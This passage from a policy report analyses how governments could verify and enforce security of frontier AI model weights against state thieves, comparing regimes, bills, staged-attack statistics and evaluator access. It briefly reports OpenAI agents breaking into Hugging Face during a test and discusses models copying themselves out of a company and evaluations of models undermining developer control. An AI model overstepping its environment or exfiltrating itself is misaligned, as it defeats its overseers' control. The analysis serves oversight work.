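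RAND's summary table also makes a stronger claim than its text. According to the table, the mandatory regime "defends against nation-state threats", but the text credits it only with the greatest "potential" for measures that could do so. The text is more credible, because legally requiring an untested defence against OC5 attackers does not ensure that it will work.

Evidence from other regimes only partly supports the high rating for mandatory standards. The mock assaults on nuclear plants suggest that compulsory tests can improve defences considerably. But the grid's security standards were also compulsory in 2009, when most of the utilities surveyed said they owned no critical assets. RAND's mandatory regime has a similar weakness. Developers would register their models and assess themselves before the regulator placed them in a risk tier. If the tier depended heavily on the self-assessment,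 a developer would have reason to understate its model's capabilities.

The medium rating for federal authorisation now looks too high. It rests on the assumption that the government would refuse to use an insecure model, but FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts. Section 1513 would create a similar regime within the Pentagon. Its coverage would be limited in the way RAND predicted, because developers could avoid the requirements by staying out of defence work.

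Industry certification has one advantage that the ratings don't fully reflect. Mitch and colleagues suggest that companies might follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them than if officials imposed them. The SL5 draft offers some support for this, since developers' security staff helped write requirements stricter than any that US law imposes on them. But helping to write a standard is much easier for a company than moving its research into a sealed building.

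The burden rating counts what developers would pay but not what the public would lose if a state stole a model. To account for that loss, RAND advises policymakers to choose a regime according to how dangerous they think AI could become. RAND says government-led regimes and strict standards may be warranted if they expect catastrophic harm, while an industry scheme or voluntary cooperation may be enough if they expect more moderate harm.

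The Trump administration has so far favoured the lighter options. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which promotes AI for cyber defence and rejects the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. RAND's mandatory regime differs from licensing because a developer would not need permission to begin, but a regulator that could suspend a company's operations would have much of a licensing authority's power.

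### Federal bills in 2026

In Congress, proposals on model theft have focused on reporting it. S. 4656, a Senate bill, covers companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the bill would cover thefts that the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not. The definition also includes some cases in which a model acts autonomously.

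In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors and give them voluntary guidance. Compulsory reporting would be useful even if security measures were voluntary, because the government would learn about the thefts that companies detect and could warn other developers about the methods. But a contractor with weak monitoring would detect fewer incidents and therefore report fewer.

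The 2027 NDAA could make some of these ideas law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Basumallik and colleagues list provisions in the two drafts on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and on competition among AI suppliers. Congress could also use the final bill to set the deadline that Section 1513 lacks.

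In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then called for the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, to include language on containment, meaning measures that keep an AI system from acting outside its assigned environment. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

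A containment rule could also protect weights from theft. The SL5 Task Force notes that defences against a model copying itself out of a company largely overlap with defences against a state stealing it. For instance, a cap on outgoing data would slow both. Lawmakers who worry more about runaway AI than about Chinese espionage could therefore support many of the same controls.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions concern the danger of releasing a model, so a developer could comply with them and still leave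 its weights poorly protected.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Basumallik and colleagues expect that supporters of overriding state AI laws may try again through the 2027 NDAA, after failing with the previous year's bill. The state laws on weight security are weak, but if Congress overrode them without replacing them with a federal duty, US developers would have fewer legal obligations to protect their weights than they had in 2026.

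## Whether security against state-level attackers could be verified and enforced

State hackers have broken into organisations in at least four of the five sectors in this table, and researchers suspect North Korea of breaking into the fifth. None of the five regimes tests the organisations it covers against an attacker with a state's resources.

| Regime | Organisations covered | Attacker the rules assume | Who checks | Time from legal basis to force | Heaviest well-documented sanction | Known state intrusions |
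|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors (CMMC) | Up to about 200,000 | None, except skilled state-backed intruders at Level 3 | The firms themselves; some government assessments | Almost 6 years, for self-assessments only | $13 million fraud settlement (2026) | China took 614 gigabytes of Navy data (2018); Russia stayed in some networks for six months or more |
| Power grid (NERC CIP) | About 1,670 | None defined | Regional auditors, mostly from utilities' records | 2 years 8 months | $10 million fine (2019) | Dragonfly, mostly in business networks; Volt Typhoon, at a utility outside the rules |
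| Government cloud (FedRAMP) | Several hundred services | None defined | Assessors the companies pay, then FedRAMP | About 2 years, from a 2011 policy | Ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High (2023), then reversed | China read officials' email (2023); Russia read Microsoft's own (2023–24) |
| Nuclear plants | About 55 sites | A secret description of an armed force, excluding enemy states | NRC inspectors and mock attackers | Tests began before the 2005 law | Two-year shutdown of Peach Bottom (1987) | Dragonfly, in Wolf Creek's business network (2017) |
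| Large EU banks (DORA) | Those that authorities select | Real groups, chosen for each test | Testers the bank hires, under the authority's control | 2 years | None for a poor test, which has no pass mark | Polish banks (2017), before the rule; North Korea suspected |

Readers cannot use the last column to rank the regimes, because it includes only intrusions that someone noticed and disclosed. Several happened in systems the rules did not cover, such as Microsoft's test account, Wolf Creek's business network and the small utility in Littleton. Where the rules applied, the penalties were mostly modest. A large company can easily afford a $13 million payment, and the one long shutdown was over reactor safety, not security.

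### How AI developers differ

Many of the contractor programme's problems came from the number of firms it covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on one developer's policy proposal, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. It suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

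*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) favors private auditors for companies that sell AI to the government, because agencies lack the staff and skills to do the audits themselves. Officials would still make the final decision. This advice draws on the Pentagon's experience with its contractors. The redesign of CMMC cut the number of contractors needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. An agency that could not audit that many companies could still audit five frontier AI developers.

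Frontier developers also have far more money than a family-owned machine shop. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for evaluating AI. That is about $200 million a year each, 20 times FedRAMP's annual budget. Strict security burdens frontier developers more by slowing their research than by adding to their expenses.

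AI developers' systems change quickly, which makes their security harder to check. Harper reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that security has to be continuous and move at "the pace of the threat". CMMC requires a complete new assessment after a significant network change. Under that rule, an AI developer might need a new assessment before the assessors had finished the last one.

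The loss of model weights is permanent, so a regulator of AI developers would have to find a weakness before a thief did. But most of the fraud settlements with defence contractors came five years or more after the fault.

### What a failed attack proves

A staged attack is the most direct test of whether someone could steal the weights, but a good result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a test team has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding in any one attempt. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long run of failures would be unlikely, so the failures put a ceiling on *p*. By the usual convention, the ceiling is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

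(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent attacks, all of which fail | Highest success rate still plausible (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

A developer that has stopped three separate attacks can claim only that the testers' success rate is probably below 63 percent. It would have to stop 59 attacks to claim that the rate is probably below 5 percent.

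Time is the main obstacle to running 59 tests. The EU's bank tests include at least 12 weeks of covert attack, so 59 in a row would take more than 13 years, and the developer would have replaced most of the tested systems long before the end. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the total would be about €30 million even at €500,000 per test, the top of the range in BAUER GROUP's guide.

Running the attacks at the same time would save years, but they would no longer be independent, because the teams would alert the defenders and many would try the same things. If 59 teams all called the same helpdesk to ask for a new password, that would be closer to one test than to 59.

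A 5 percent success rate is also less reassuring against a state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, because the state can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts have a better than even chance of at least one success.

The most serious limit is that *p* describes only the testers. A team with publicly known tools might fail 59 times against a server that an intelligence service could enter in an afternoon, using a software flaw that only it knows about. No number of failures by the team would establish an upper bound on the intelligence service's success rate. Giving testers a head start, as bank tests sometimes do, would narrow the gap, but somebody would have to guess how much help matches a state's advantages.

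A successful staged attack is much more informative than a failed one. If testers copy out a decoy file even once, that casts serious doubt on the developer's claim to have stopped attackers of that class, and its engineers know what to fix. Regulators would do better to use staged attacks to find weaknesses than to pass a developer because an attack failed.

### A limit that an inspector can measure

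Some protections don't depend on the attacker's skill. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, and the only link out of the room that holds them can physically pass no more than one gigabyte a day. Copying them over that link would take a hobbyist or an intelligence service 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, because neither can make the link faster. A thief who compressed the model to a quarter of its size would still need 500 days, by which time free downloadable models would probably have overtaken it.

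An inspector could check the limit with a cable search and a dummy-file test, the same methods as for the cap in the SL5 draft. The task force has not yet set a figure for that cap. One gigabyte a day averages about 12 kilobytes per second, less than twice the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

A popular product would be hard to run under the cap. At roughly four bytes of text per token, one gigabyte a day allows about 250 million tokens, or 500,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That might be enough for a developer's own researchers, but not for a service with many millions of users. The developer could serve more people from more sites, but each site would need its own copy of the weights. A thief with access to 100 sites could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and have all of them in 20 days.

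Even a perfect cap leaves other routes open:

- **Insiders.** Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket, so an engineer who can reach the machines may not need the network at all.
- **Removed hardware.** Data centres regularly replace failed drives. Someone has to track each one until it is destroyed, and a thief could swap or steal it on the way.
- **The cap itself.** A supplier could build a hidden weakness into the device, or an administrator could change its settings.
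- **Other signals.** A second cable, a hidden radio or the signals that equipment leaks would all bypass the link.

The cap on outgoing data also does little to protect small secrets. A description of a new training method might fill a few megabytes, which would pass through in minutes. The cap does not stop an intruder from altering the model either.

Searches at the door and an inventory of drives would reduce the risk from insiders and discarded hardware, but both depend on people doing a dull job properly for years. An inspector who measures the link also cannot know whether someone plugs in a second cable after the inspection.

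### Who could do the checking

An assessor paid by the developer could probably be trusted to time a dummy file, because another assessor could check the result. Relying on one is riskier when the assessment requires judgement. Microsoft's assessors reportedly told FedRAMP in private that they could not get the information they needed, and the official process carried on. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself and paying from a fund that all developers pay into. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

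Only governments have hackers who come close to matching a state-level attacker, and the mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined would use them to test companies' security. But an intelligence agency that used a secret software flaw in a test would risk revealing it to the company, so it would probably hold back its best tools. The test would then be weaker than a real operation by an equally capable service.

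Developers would also worry about government testing. The government buys AI from some of them and has fought Anthropic in court, and its testers would learn how to reach the weights. Developers would more readily accept a testing team with no role in buying AI or gathering intelligence, though such a team might be less skilled.

Resident inspectors, like those the NRC keeps at nuclear plants, would be the best way to catch changes made after an inspection, such as a newly added cable. Placing six at each of five developers would require 30 people and cost $30 million a year, assuming $1 million per inspector, a generous figure meant to compete with industry pay. It would be harder to find 30 people who understand both AI systems and foreign intelligence services and would rather inspect a frontier developer than work for one.

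### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR had placed six employees at the company and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

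METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and how much its findings depended on it, which is more than readers of an ordinary audit usually learn. In a report on weight security, the redactions would be heavier and easier to justify, since the best evidence would be a description of how to steal the weights. The public would have to rely on the evaluators' word, though a regulator with legal powers could read the whole report.

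OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

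Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

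The limit on talking to employees would be a serious flaw in a security inspection. Insiders, often from the security team, exposed most of the defence contractors that lied about their scores, and a worried engineer is much less likely to speak with the employer in the room. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

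A harsher criticism is that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to the company socially, and present only for as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October agreement, reached after Gyges wrote, protects METR's right to publish, but it does not give METR the authority of bank supervisors, who can order a bank to make changes and whom the bank cannot send away.

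The announced assessments cover what models do and whether the safeguards on them work, but none tests whether a thief could copy the weights. Still, two developers let outsiders work on sensitive systems within about two months of promising to, so it should be possible to comply with a law that required similar access for security inspectors.

Those inspectors would become targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also reported that attackers systematically probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. If a developer were well defended, a foreign intelligence service might target an inspector's laptop instead, so inspectors would need to meet the same security standard as the staff they inspect.

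### Grading how hard the auditor looked

A certificate usually records what an organisation passed, but not how thoroughly anyone checked. The AI auditing institute AVERI has proposed a scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels. Its founder, former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, published the scale with more than 30 researchers and governance experts. At Level 1, outsiders do limited testing with restricted access, roughly as they do now. Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Auditors at the higher levels take less on trust, and at the top they try to rule out deception by the company as well as honest mistakes.

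Combining the scale with RAND's security levels would make a certificate much harder to misread. A developer might claim SL4 at Assurance Level 1, meaning it says it could stop most state operations but outsiders have seen little of the evidence. Another might have SL3 at Assurance Level 4, and a government choosing where to keep a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the second developer. If GCC High's certificate had included such a grade, it would have carried the warning that appeared only in its cover report.

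The scale can only be used to grade clear claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims that someone could prove or disprove. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Weight security is in a better position, at least in part, because an auditor can disprove some claims about it, such as that data leaves a room no faster than one gigabyte a day, though no assurance level would let an auditor disprove the claim that a company's staff include no foreign agents.

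### Penalties that a government would use

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty is larger than what the company saves by breaking the rule. If a developer saves $50 million by delaying a control, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the delay. The EU's maximum, about $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, would be enough. At the same odds, a $1 million fine under California's law would deter only a delay that saved less than $100,000.

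With better inspection, a much smaller fine can have the same effect. If the chance of discovery rose to nine in ten, about $56 million would be enough. Resident inspectors would therefore strengthen enforcement even if the legislature never raised the penalties, though the penalties in most US state laws would still fall far short.

Threatening to withhold government contracts works only if the developer wants them and the government can manage without the developer. FedRAMP authorised GCC High partly because agencies already used it, and the Pentagon would not turn away thousands of uncertified suppliers. Officials will sometimes act against a leading developer, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But that dispute was over how the military could use the company's models, and the Pentagon had other developers to turn to. A government that wanted its threats to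 be believed would keep at least two suppliers and finish its security checks before agencies came to depend on a model.

The strongest sanction is an order to stop work. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart for two years. Its customers could get electricity elsewhere. But a frontier developer that stopped for two years would probably never catch up, and its government might lose a tool it relied on for defence, so a company could easily doubt that a regulator would impose such a severe sanction.

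Smaller stoppages would be more credible. A regulator could forbid a developer to copy its weights to a new site, or to begin using its next model, until the developer fixed a specific fault. The regulator could also require immediate temporary protection, as the NRC does after a failed exercise. For example, the developer might have to disconnect the weights from the research network. The mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues describe could allow such measures, since it includes corrective plans and graduated penalties as well as suspension.

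The Institute for Security and Technology puts more weight on liability, arguing that holding developers responsible for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give their other duties consequences. That may work when a model causes harm under its developer's control, but it works poorly for theft. The thief has a strong incentive to hide the copy, and a victim years later would have to prove that the harm came from that copy and not from a similar model.

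### The case that a mandate would become paper compliance

Neither developers nor regulators have much reason to prefer a test with an uncertain outcome to a review of documents. A developer wants to know in advance what it must do to pass, and a regulator wants findings it can defend in court. Documents meet both needs, but they can be false or incomplete. MORSECORP submitted a false score, most utilities in the 2009 survey submitted lists with no critical assets, and Microsoft submitted a security plan that did not mention its engineers in China.

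Demanding checks also tend not to last. The Pentagon suspended its outside assessments months before they were due to become widespread, and the NRC will have plants run their own mock assaults after the current cycle. Industry had complained about the burden in both cases, and neither agency argued that the threat had receded.

A regulator of weight security would find such pressure even harder to resist, because after five years without a known theft, developers could list the projects that security rules had delayed, but the regulator could not identify any theft that it had prevented. By then, a certificate might even do harm, because officials who believed that a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service might let it keep a more dangerous model than they would otherwise have allowed.

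Supporters of a mandate can reply that most of these failures happened where no one independent was checking. Many contractors sharply lowered their self-assessed scores after the Pentagon merely announced reviews. Legislators can write a new law without the features they know caused the trouble: unchecked self-assessments, firms that chose their own scope, and assessors who wanted to keep their clients.

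The reply is much weaker against political pressure. Congress had legally required the mock assaults, and the NRC still decided to hand them over. A clearer law might have prevented that decision, but a later Congress could change that law.

### The case that it would not

Nuclear plants offer the best evidence that a mandate can produce real security. Mock attackers once beat almost half of the plants they tested and now rarely beat any, even though the attackers have become stronger. Frontier developers resemble those plants more than they resemble the 200,000 contractors, because they are few and rich and keep their most valuable asset in guarded buildings. A mandate could also require physical limits such as the traffic cap, which a company cannot meet by writing a better policy.

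Voluntary commitments can also be empty. Anthropic narrowed its commitment on insiders about a week before it announced that it had met its own standard, and no outsider could stop the change. Many known state intrusions also began with gaps that a competent inspector would have found, such as the missing two-factor login on Microsoft's test account. A rule that closed such gaps would make each theft slower and more expensive, even if it never stopped an OC5 operation.

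Sceptics have good reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear plants. A plant's attackers must arrive in person, in numbers that the NRC can specify, and new software flaws do not make its fences obsolete. The nuclear rules also exclude attacks by foreign governments, which matter most here. A state that fails one way will try another, as Storm-0558 did.

This answer is a stronger reason to limit what a mandate promises than to reject a mandate. An inspector can establish that the link is slow, that every drive is accounted for and that staff noticed the last staged attack. If the law instead requires a certificate that no state could steal the weights, the developer will have to supply a document whose claim the inspector cannot test.
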